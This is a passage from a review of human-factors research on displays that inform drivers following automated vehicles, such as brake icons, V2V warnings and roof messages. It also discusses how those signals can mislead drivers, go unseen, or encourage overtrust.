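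A simulator experiment by the same group points toward the second explanation. *Supporting Car-Following Behavior through V2V-Based Beyond-Visual-Range Information Display* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar displays on the following car's own windshield. The headway display also had a warning circle, yet it cut response time by 0.66 seconds, as much as the brake icon did. It was much easier to see, filling about 7 degrees of the driver's view, whereas a screen 64 cm wide fills only 1.2 degrees from 30 meters away.

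The brake icon prompts quick responses, but it may also lead drivers to brake when they don't need to, because it shows that the front car is braking but not how hard or how far away it is. Gu and colleagues warn that unnecessary braking could disrupt the traffic behind and waste fuel. Their experiment could not measure how often this would happen, because the SUV also had to slow down in every planned braking event. On a real road, the vehicle in the middle might have 80 meters to spare and be able to coast instead of braking.

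### From a human-driven SUV to an automated vehicle

People drove both of the leading cars, so the experiment tested the value of the information, not how people respond to automated vehicles. The braking signal came from the front car's pedal and the distances came from satellite receivers on the cars, so the SUV did not detect anything itself.

Gu and colleagues argue that the sensors for adaptive cruise control or more advanced automation could supply the same information. It would probably come a little later, because a pedal sensor responds before the car loses speed, while radar responds only after its speed changes. A camera could detect brake lights instead, but it would miss a car that slowed without showing them.

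The benefit also depends on how quickly the vehicle in the middle reacts. If an automated vehicle brakes 0.3 seconds after the car ahead of it, its own brake lights come on almost as soon as the icon would, so the icon adds little warning. If it reacts as slowly as a person, the icon could help as much as it did in the experiment. In the road data that Hu and colleagues analyzed, Waymo's vehicles responded to changes in the traffic ahead more slowly than human drivers did, which suggests that the icon could give following drivers some extra warning, although the vehicles might react much faster in an emergency.

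The participants were also unusually well prepared. The experimenters explained each display beforehand and asked participants to explain it back. Each session had 20 planned braking events, so everybody soon knew what to expect. Nobody tested how a driver would interpret a red car icon on first seeing it in traffic.

All of them were experienced drivers aged 23 to 45, chosen for safety. The lack of novices may be a smaller problem than it seems, because half of the 40 people in the simulator experiment had held a license for a year or less, and the displays helped them about as much as they helped the experienced drivers. Sheng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Leading Vehicle*, have since worked on braking displays specifically for novices.

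The most important difference for automated vehicles is probably the kind of hazard. In the experiment, the hidden cause was always a braking car. An automated taxi also stops for pedestrians, debris, sirens and false detections, and a brake icon does not light up for any of these. The video would show a pedestrian, but after a false detection it would show an empty road, and the driver would have to work out what that meant.

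### What following drivers want to know

Before choosing displays, the same group (Gu, Sheng and colleagues) asked drivers what information they wanted. For *From Brake Lights to Beyond*, they held six focus groups with 38 drivers in China: 16 experienced private motorists, 11 novices, six long-haul truck drivers, and five safety drivers who supervise automated taxis.

Thirteen participants wanted to know about obstacles in the lane, the most common request for information about the road ahead. Fewer asked about crashes, congestion or animals. Ten wanted to know what the vehicle ahead intended to do, since an indicator doesn't show, for example, that a driver plans to cross several lanes to reach an exit. Some also wanted to know whether the driver ahead was tired or aggressive, although others raised concerns about privacy.

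Participants disagreed about how to present this information. Nineteen favored icons and 14 favored text. Most of the novices wanted as little information as possible, while three of the truck drivers wanted details such as patches of fog or objects on the road. Trucks need a long distance to stop, so their drivers have more use for warnings about what is far ahead.

In comments about ordinary brake lights, eight novices said that they braked as soon as the lights ahead came on, whereas eight experienced drivers admitted that they had stopped paying them much attention. Eight participants complained that electric cars sometimes slowed sharply without showing brake lights when the driver lifted off the accelerator.

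The five safety drivers had seen at work how other people react to automated taxis. They agreed that drivers behind often blamed the taxi for congestion caused by the traffic ahead, overtook it and cut in front, which slowed the taxi further. If these observations are right, a display showing the queue ahead could make drivers more patient, because they would see that overtaking gained them nothing. No experiment has yet measured that effect, and safety drivers have some reason to defend their vehicles.

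The group then had another 30 drivers try the brake icon and the live video on the road. Twenty-eight said such information would help them. Seventeen preferred the icon, mostly because it was simple, and six preferred the video, which could reveal a hidden cyclist or show that the front car was about to turn. The icon scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point usability scale. Two people opposed any such display because it might block the rear view of the driver in front. This objection applies less to a vehicle that uses roof sensors.

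These preferences fit the braking results, but they are not fully independent evidence. The field study and the braking experiment used the same road, screen and number of drivers, and may have shared participants.

Drivers' opinions of video also vary with how much they like new technology. A separate survey with the same main title, *From Brake Lights to Beyond*, showed 165 Chinese drivers videos of eight rear displays. Those who enjoy using new technology rated all the displays as more usable, especially live video. Each extra point on the scale for liking technology went with about 12 more usability points for video and about 8 for text, signs or animations. Drivers who liked technology most rated the video best and those who liked it least rated it worst, so a company that tested designs on its own engineers could easily choose the wrong one.

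### Warnings sent by radio

The information could also reach the driver inside the following car. Many cars already have forward collision warnings. In an analysis of real crashes cited by Gu and colleagues, cars with these warnings had 27% fewer police-reported rear-end crashes. But the systems mainly monitor the vehicle directly ahead, which can block their view just as it blocks the driver's. With vehicle-to-vehicle radio, a car farther up the road can signal that it is braking, and a display in the following car can show the message.

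Yan and colleagues initially tested this idea with 12 people, who watched videos of the three-car scenario and pressed a key when they felt they had to brake. With either a warning sign or a live video, participants lifted their hands 0.9 seconds sooner and pressed the key 0.5 seconds sooner than with no display. Both displays indicated the first car's braking two seconds before the second car began to slow, so participants used only part of the two seconds. They apparently got ready to brake and then waited to see whether they needed to. They found the sign easier to use, and seven of the 12 complained that the video distracted them or blocked their view.

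The larger simulator experiment by Gu and colleagues covered 1,200 braking events, including some in which the front car braked at 9.6 m/s². The brake icon cut response time by 0.65 seconds and raised the minimum time to collision by about 3 seconds. The distance and headway displays raised it by 2.5 and 2.2 seconds. The video produced no measurable gain in safety, and participants spent 9 percentage points less of their time looking at the road ahead with the video than without a display.

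Only the brake icon improved both response time and minimum time to collision on the road and in the simulator. The distance display and the video made people brake sooner on the road but not in the simulator, while the headway display did so only in the simulator. The brake icon's consistency is a better argument for a simple display than the exact number of seconds in either experiment.

Radio has a clear advantage in fog, where a driver may not be able to read a screen on the vehicle ahead. Ren, Zhao and colleagues tested radio-based collision warnings in simulated dense fog (*Impact of Connected Collision Warning Information System on Freeway Driving Behavior*, 2025). When drivers received warnings, they followed the information about the vehicle ahead more consistently, and their compliance differed less between slow following and emergency braking. According to Gu and colleagues, a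 related study by Ren's team found that information from vehicles farther ahead also reduced crash risk in fog.

The disadvantage of radio is that both cars need equipment. If 24% of cars had it and they were spread evenly through traffic, both the braking car and the following car would have it in only about 6% of cases (0.24 × 0.24). If 24% of vehicles had a rear screen instead, 24% of following drivers would have one in front of them, with no new equipment in their own cars. But only drivers close enough to read the screen would benefit, while a radio message can reach a whole line of cars at once.

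### Roof messages that explain a stop

Some automated taxis already show other road users why they have stopped. Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) reported that the industry had no standard for such signals. One company, Drive.ai, was testing vans in Dallas that displayed English text on their sides, where a driver directly behind could hardly have read it.

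Waymo uses an LED dome on the roof, which drivers can see from behind. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two messages for the company's Jaguar taxis. Moving gray and white rectangles signal to pedestrians that the taxi is yielding to them, and a yellow pedestrian symbol means that somebody is crossing the road. The symbol shows drivers behind the taxi why it has stopped, since the taxi may block their view of the pedestrian.

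The dome also shows when a rider is getting out. Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) presents this message as part of an effort to stop people from opening doors into the path of cyclists. Electrek (2023) reported that the icons are meant for other vehicles as well as cyclists, and that they also cover riders getting in. A driver behind a taxi at the curb can therefore tell an ordinary drop-off from a breakdown, provided the driver can see the icon and knows what it means.

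These messages serve a different purpose from the brake icon. The driver behind should already be braking by the time the pedestrian symbol shows why the taxi has stopped, but must still decide whether to wait or pull out and pass. A driver who thinks the taxi has stopped for no reason may well pass. Someone who does so at 5 m/s and first sees the pedestrian from 5 meters away has one second to react. Response times and minimum time to collision behind the taxi would not show whether the symbol discourages passing. Researchers would have to compare how many drivers pull out with and without the symbol.

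## When external information misleads or goes unseen

The pedestrian symbol on a Waymo taxi's roof helps the driver behind only if that driver sees it and reads it correctly. A driver who thinks it means the pedestrians have finished crossing may pull out more confidently than one who saw no symbol. A display can therefore make following more dangerous. The rear-display experiments described so far were not designed to test false signals, so they could hardly have detected this harm.

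### Feeling sure and being right

Suppose an automated taxi is braking because of a fault and will stop in its lane. The driver behind may be sure or unsure about this, and right or wrong:

| Driver | Belief | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | It will stop in the lane | Brakes early and leaves room |
| Sure and wrong | It will pull over | Keeps most of the speed and expects the lane to clear |
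| Unsure and right | It will probably stop in the lane, but may pull over | Brakes and watches for a move to the side |
| Unsure and wrong | It will probably pull over, but may stop in the lane | Eases off and keeps a foot over the brake |

Drivers who are confident but wrong are in the most danger, yet they score as high on a questionnaire about confidence as drivers who are confident and right. If a display made unsure drivers confident but wrong, the ratings would make it look like a success.

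In 100 stops, 20 of them caused by faults, the warning light from the earlier example misses two faults and gives four false alarms. A driver who thinks the light is infallible feels sure every time but is wrong at those six stops. If researchers show this driver only stops where the light is correct, the driver is right every time and gives the same confidence rating.

Researchers could measure certainty and correctness together by asking drivers for a percentage. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, compares the stated probability with what happened:

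score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. Without a warning light, a driver who always gives a 20% chance of a fault scores 0.64 when there is one and 0.04 when there isn't, an average of 0.16. A driver who is always certain of a drop-off averages 0.20. Both would answer "drop-off" if researchers asked only for the most likely cause, so the percentage shows a difference that Endsley's three levels of awareness do not.

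Some studies do check whether drivers are right about what is happening. *Investigating HMIs to Foster Communications between Conventional Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (Avetisyan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2023) analyzed data from 44 people who drove in virtual reality, turning left across the path of an oncoming automated vehicle at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. After each drive, they answered multiple-choice questions about what had happened. They scored higher when a message appeared on the automated vehicle or on their own windshield than when they saw no message. However, the message said that the lights had failed and who should go first, and the questions covered the same information, so a high score may only mean that the participant had read the message.

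Researchers can only find out whether drivers check a display against the road by running trials in which the display fails. Showing "pulling over" on a vehicle that then stops in its lane tests whether drivers believe the display or the movement. Showing a message late tests whether drivers wait for it before braking. Omitting a fault symbol that the vehicle normally shows when it stops tests whether drivers assume that nothing is wrong. The first failure each participant encounters is the most informative, because people are on their guard afterwards.

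### Signals that people do not understand

Designers often hope people will work out a new light pattern by themselves. Rossi-Alvarez, Grove and colleagues at Virginia Tech tested this on a closed track with 40 people aged 18 to 55 (*Impact of Highly Automated Vehicle (L4/5 AV) External Communication*, 2022). Two cars looked driverless, but each had a driver disguised as an empty seat. A light bar on the front glowed steadily while the car was driving, flashed from the ends toward the middle before the car stopped, and blinked three times before it set off.

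Each participant saw 18 trials, ten as a pedestrian at the roadside and eight as a passenger in an ordinary car. Nobody explained the patterns, and relatively few participants understood them even after repeated exposure. Rossi-Alvarez and colleagues concluded that road users might need training.

The pedestrians were willing to cross in 72.6% of trials in which a car turned right, compared with 83.9% of those in which both cars went straight. Their willingness did not change significantly from trial to trial, so there is no clear sign that growing familiarity with the lights affected it. But the traffic situation also changed between trials, which could have hidden a modest effect.

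These results apply only partly to following drivers. A driver may spend several minutes behind the same vehicle and see its signals many times, which should make them easier to learn. But the passengers at Virginia Tech could study the lights without having to drive, and the lights were on the front of the cars, where a driver behind could not have seen them.

Explaining a display seems to help. Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021) argue that instruction helps pedestrians understand the vehicle better, which also improves their trust and decisions. Their paper appears to be an earlier report of the parking-lot experiment by Liu and Hirayama. But the display in that experiment was never wrong, so we cannot tell from the higher ratings whether instruction made people better at judging the car or only more willing to believe the message.

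Instruction also reaches only some drivers. A carmaker can explain a rear display to its customers, but the drivers who need to understand it are in other cars. Driving schools could teach new drivers, but those who passed their test decades ago would have to learn on the road. This is a reason to use familiar signs, such as the warning symbol that did well in Hub and colleagues' study, and signals that do no harm if ignored.

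### Trusting a signal too far

People can also rely too much on a signal they understand perfectly. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave 60 pedestrians 50 crossings each in a room-sized virtual-reality simulator. In two of the groups, 35% of participants walked onto the road the first time the vehicle's external display failed. Kaleefathullah and colleagues concluded that such displays may lead people to rely too little on cues from the vehicle itself.

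A false message may not make people cautious for long. Kaleefathullah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a car sometimes showed a green walking symbol but kept going, or a "halt" symbol but stopped. Trust fell sharply after the false message but recovered immediately.

A following driver has some protection against false messages that a pedestrian at the curb lacks, because a driver watching the road can see hard braking whatever the display shows. A false message would probably do more harm earlier, while the gap is closing slowly and the driver is deciding whether to ease off the accelerator. This is a guess based on how drivers respond to ordinary cars.

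A true message can also mislead. SIP-adus' *HMI and User Education* (2022), a report from a Japanese government program on automated driving, describes a virtual-reality experiment with 100 pedestrians in five groups of 20. Four of the groups saw a slow automated vehicle with a display that read either "After you" or "I'll stop". The pedestrians in these groups crossed safely ten times, but on the eleventh crossing an ordinary car approached from the other direction.

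Participants who saw the messages generally paid less attention to their surroundings than those who crossed without a display. They treated information about one vehicle as if it applied to the whole road, so even a correct message could contribute to a near miss with the other car.

The researchers tried two remedies. For two of the five groups, the automated vehicle turned off its message so that pedestrians would look around. The group that saw "I'll stop" turn off had the fewest near misses of the five, but turning off "After you" did not restore attention. In a follow-up, 33 people studied the vehicle's abilities and limits and took a quiz before crossing. This training reduced near misses more than turning off the message did, and it worked with both wordings. Teaching people what they cannot learn from a display may therefore matter as much as teaching them what it means.

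SIP-adus also tested following drivers, with similar results. In a driving simulator, 32 people came up behind a slow automated vehicle that they could overtake. They spent more time looking at the surrounding traffic when the vehicle's rear display read "Be careful when overtaking", but less when it alternated between that warning and "After you". The invitation seems to have undone the benefit of the warning.

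Suppose the automated vehicle is traveling at 12 km/h. A driver overtaking at 50 km/h needs 2.8 seconds to gain 30 meters on it. If an oncoming car is also doing 50 km/h, the two cars together cover 79 meters in that time. A driver who takes "After you" to mean the road is clear may not check whether those 79 meters are empty.

The team then ran automated vehicles on public roads in two Japanese towns in the summer of 2022. On a national highway, where other traffic was up to 50 km/h faster, the rear messages may have encouraged drivers to slow down before overtaking. But with or without a message, many drivers began to overtake while the automated vehicle was slowing or around when it stopped. Several got in the way of oncoming traffic. SIP-adus suspected that the road and where the vehicle stopped contributed to this, and called for more observations because it had so few.

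Researchers advise against the kind of wording that caused trouble in the simulator. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 620 publications and found broad agreement that a display should describe the vehicle's state or intention and leave the decision to the other person. (SIP-adus uses "egocentric" for messages about the vehicle's own intention, whereas Tran and colleagues use it for instructions addressed to the pedestrian.) For a following driver, "Stopping" is safer than "Go ahead" because it remains true even if there is oncoming traffic.

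### Blocked signals and the wrong reader

A driver cannot use a display hidden behind another car. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *An AV-MV negotiation method based on synchronous prompt information*. Twenty-four drivers watched and rated eight six-second videos of a road where parked cars left room for only one vehicle at a time. An automated vehicle, partly hidden by the car in front of it, approached from the opposite direction and either gave way or kept going. In some videos, it projected a colored light symbol onto the road to show which it would do. In others, the same symbol appeared on the driver's own dashboard, in both places or nowhere.

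The dashboard message might seem the obvious answer to a blocked view. But when the automated vehicle gave way, participants found the projected light clearer than the dashboard message, and showing both was not significantly clearer than the light alone. Most still preferred to have both:

| Preferred signal | When the automated vehicle gave way | When it kept going |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard only | 2 drivers | 2 drivers |
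| Projected light only | 8 drivers | 4 drivers |
| Both | 14 drivers | 18 drivers |

Li and colleagues explain that a dashboard message does not show which vehicle sent it, so the driver has to look for the sender on the road. A light projected on the road shows where it comes from, but not who it is meant for. The view was only partly blocked, so the light had a better chance of being seen than it would have had behind a truck.

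In the junction experiment, drivers slowed more after a "yield" message on their own windshield than after the same message on the automated vehicle. Some found the windshield message easier to notice and could tell that it was meant for them. According to the abstract, the windshield message was also better for situation awareness, but the difference between the two displays was not significant.

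Both experiments involved oncoming vehicles. The dashboard's main weakness matters less when following, because a driver who receives a message about the vehicle directly ahead knows where to look. That driver can also usually see the rear display. A driver farther back may not be able to see it, and a radio message to that driver would have to identify its source, which could be two or three cars ahead.

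Li and colleagues raised the problem of the wrong reader but did not test it. Their color code shows how it could arise. A red light meant that the automated vehicle would stop and let the other driver go, and a green arrow meant that it would keep going. An oncoming driver who read these colors like a traffic light would stop at the red light, when it was safe to go, and go at the green arrow, when it was not. A driver behind the automated vehicle would probably read the green arrow correctly, as a sign that the vehicle would keep going. Li and colleagues explained the code in advance, so their ratings do not show how many people would misread it without an explanation.

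Displays for pedestrians can similarly mislead following drivers. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested a cyan light strip on all four sides of an automated vehicle that blinked when the vehicle gave way. When the vehicle stops for a pedestrian, the driver behind also sees the strip blink. A driver who has learned as a pedestrian that blinking means "you can go" might take it as a signal to overtake, and so drive toward the person crossing.

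The simplest remedy is to put only messages for following drivers on the back of the vehicle. Researchers could test this by adapting the design of *Hello, is it me you're stopping for* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024), in which 30 pedestrians encountered an automated vehicle that slowed either for them or for traffic ahead. In a version for following drivers, the vehicle could signal to a pedestrian at some stops and not at others, and researchers could count how many drivers pulled out to pass.

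### Several signals at once

People can also miss signals when more than one vehicle displays them. *Impact of Highly Automated Vehicle (HAV) External Communication on Vulnerable Road User* (Rossi-Alvarez, Klauer and colleagues, 2022), a poster on the Virginia Tech experiment, reports that participants found it hard to watch and interpret two vehicles' lights at once. They often concentrated on the vehicle that seemed more dangerous. While turning their heads from one to the other, they missed the three short blinks that meant a car was about to set off.

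A following driver usually has one vehicle to watch and does not have to turn as far. But the driver also looks at mirrors, signs and neighboring lanes, so a short signal is easy to miss. Suppose the driver looks away for 2 seconds in every 10, and a signal lasts 1 second. The driver misses it completely if it starts in the first second of looking away, which happens one time in ten. If the signal stays on until the vehicle's state changes, the driver will still see it, but may do so up to 2 seconds late.

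Richer displays compete more for drivers' attention, and live video has already narrowed drivers' gaze on the road. Different codes from different carmakers would add to the problem, because a driver might follow one design while driving beside another. Tran and colleagues recommend a small set of basic signals that every automated vehicle would share, with optional additions for particular places or users. A fault symbol might belong in the basic set, since a driver could come across a broken-down vehicle of any make.

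### Are external interfaces needed at all?

Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou ask in the title of their review whether external interfaces are a "gimmick or necessity". Tran and colleagues summarize the arguments on both sides. Critics hold that pedestrians already judge vehicles mainly by their movement, so there is no communication gap to fill. They also argue that the many competing designs create unresolvable dilemmas, and that displays compete for limited attention and encourage over-reliance.

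Supporters reply that displays can replace eye contact, correct misreadings of a vehicle's movement and show more than whether it will stop or go. They also point out that road users want such displays, and suggest that automated vehicles could communicate better than human drivers.

Most of this debate concerns pedestrians, and its arguments are not equally strong for drivers following an automated vehicle. Replacing eye contact matters very little for these drivers, because they mostly see the back of the car ahead. A display's popularity is also a weak argument for it, since people may like a display that makes them feel sure when they are wrong.

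The critics' argument about movement is convincing for signals that appear when the vehicle brakes, because the following driver can already see the brake lights and the shrinking gap. It is much less convincing for signals that show a request to intervene or that a hidden car is braking, because the vehicle's movement does not reveal these at first. The best results for following drivers, from Liu, Kuge and colleagues and from Gu and colleagues, came from displays that gave this early information.

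Tran and colleagues think that asking whether displays are needed is too simple, and prefer to ask when they are needed, for whom and in what form. They compare the dispute to the history of turn signals and brake lights, which people once saw as optional additions to hand signals. The comparison is encouraging for supporters of displays, but it leaves out inventions that never caught on.

Little of the research they counted helps answer this question for following drivers. Of the 620 publications, 424 dealt with pedestrians and 73 with drivers, including those who meet the automated vehicle head-on or at junctions. Only 14, or about 2%, looked at malfunctions, misleading signals, overtrust and similar problems. These counts may be slightly low because the team took some categories from titles and abstracts alone. The search dates from July 2025, so it missed the newest experiments on following.

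*eHMI for All* is the most direct test of one design on different road users. Forty people aged 21 to 30 took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver in virtual reality, with and without the blinking strip. As drivers, they had to turn left at an unmarked intersection where an ordinary car was waiting on the right and an automated vehicle was coming toward them. Under German priority rules, each of the three had to wait for another, so one of them had to give up its right of way.

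| Average over all three roles | Without the strip | With the strip |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding (1–5) | 3.11 | 3.93 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Feeling of safety (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Mental demand (1–20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |

Colley and colleagues conclude that a single design can work for everyone. The ratings support this for the roles they tested, but the behavioral results differed by role. Drivers entered the intersection after 13.8 seconds with the strip and 15.1 seconds without it, whereas cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer with the strip. Pedestrians showed no significant difference in when they stepped into the street.

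The experiment provides little evidence about whether a following driver needs the strip. The oncoming vehicle's signal broke a deadlock, which does not arise between a driver and the vehicle directly ahead. Colley and colleagues also write that they left the strip unexplained to see whether people would understand it intuitively. But they told participants, in the introductory text in their appendix, that it would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross.

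The automated vehicle also gave way in every scenario, so going sooner was always right. A participant who went whenever the strip blinked would have done as well as one who first checked that the vehicle was slowing down.
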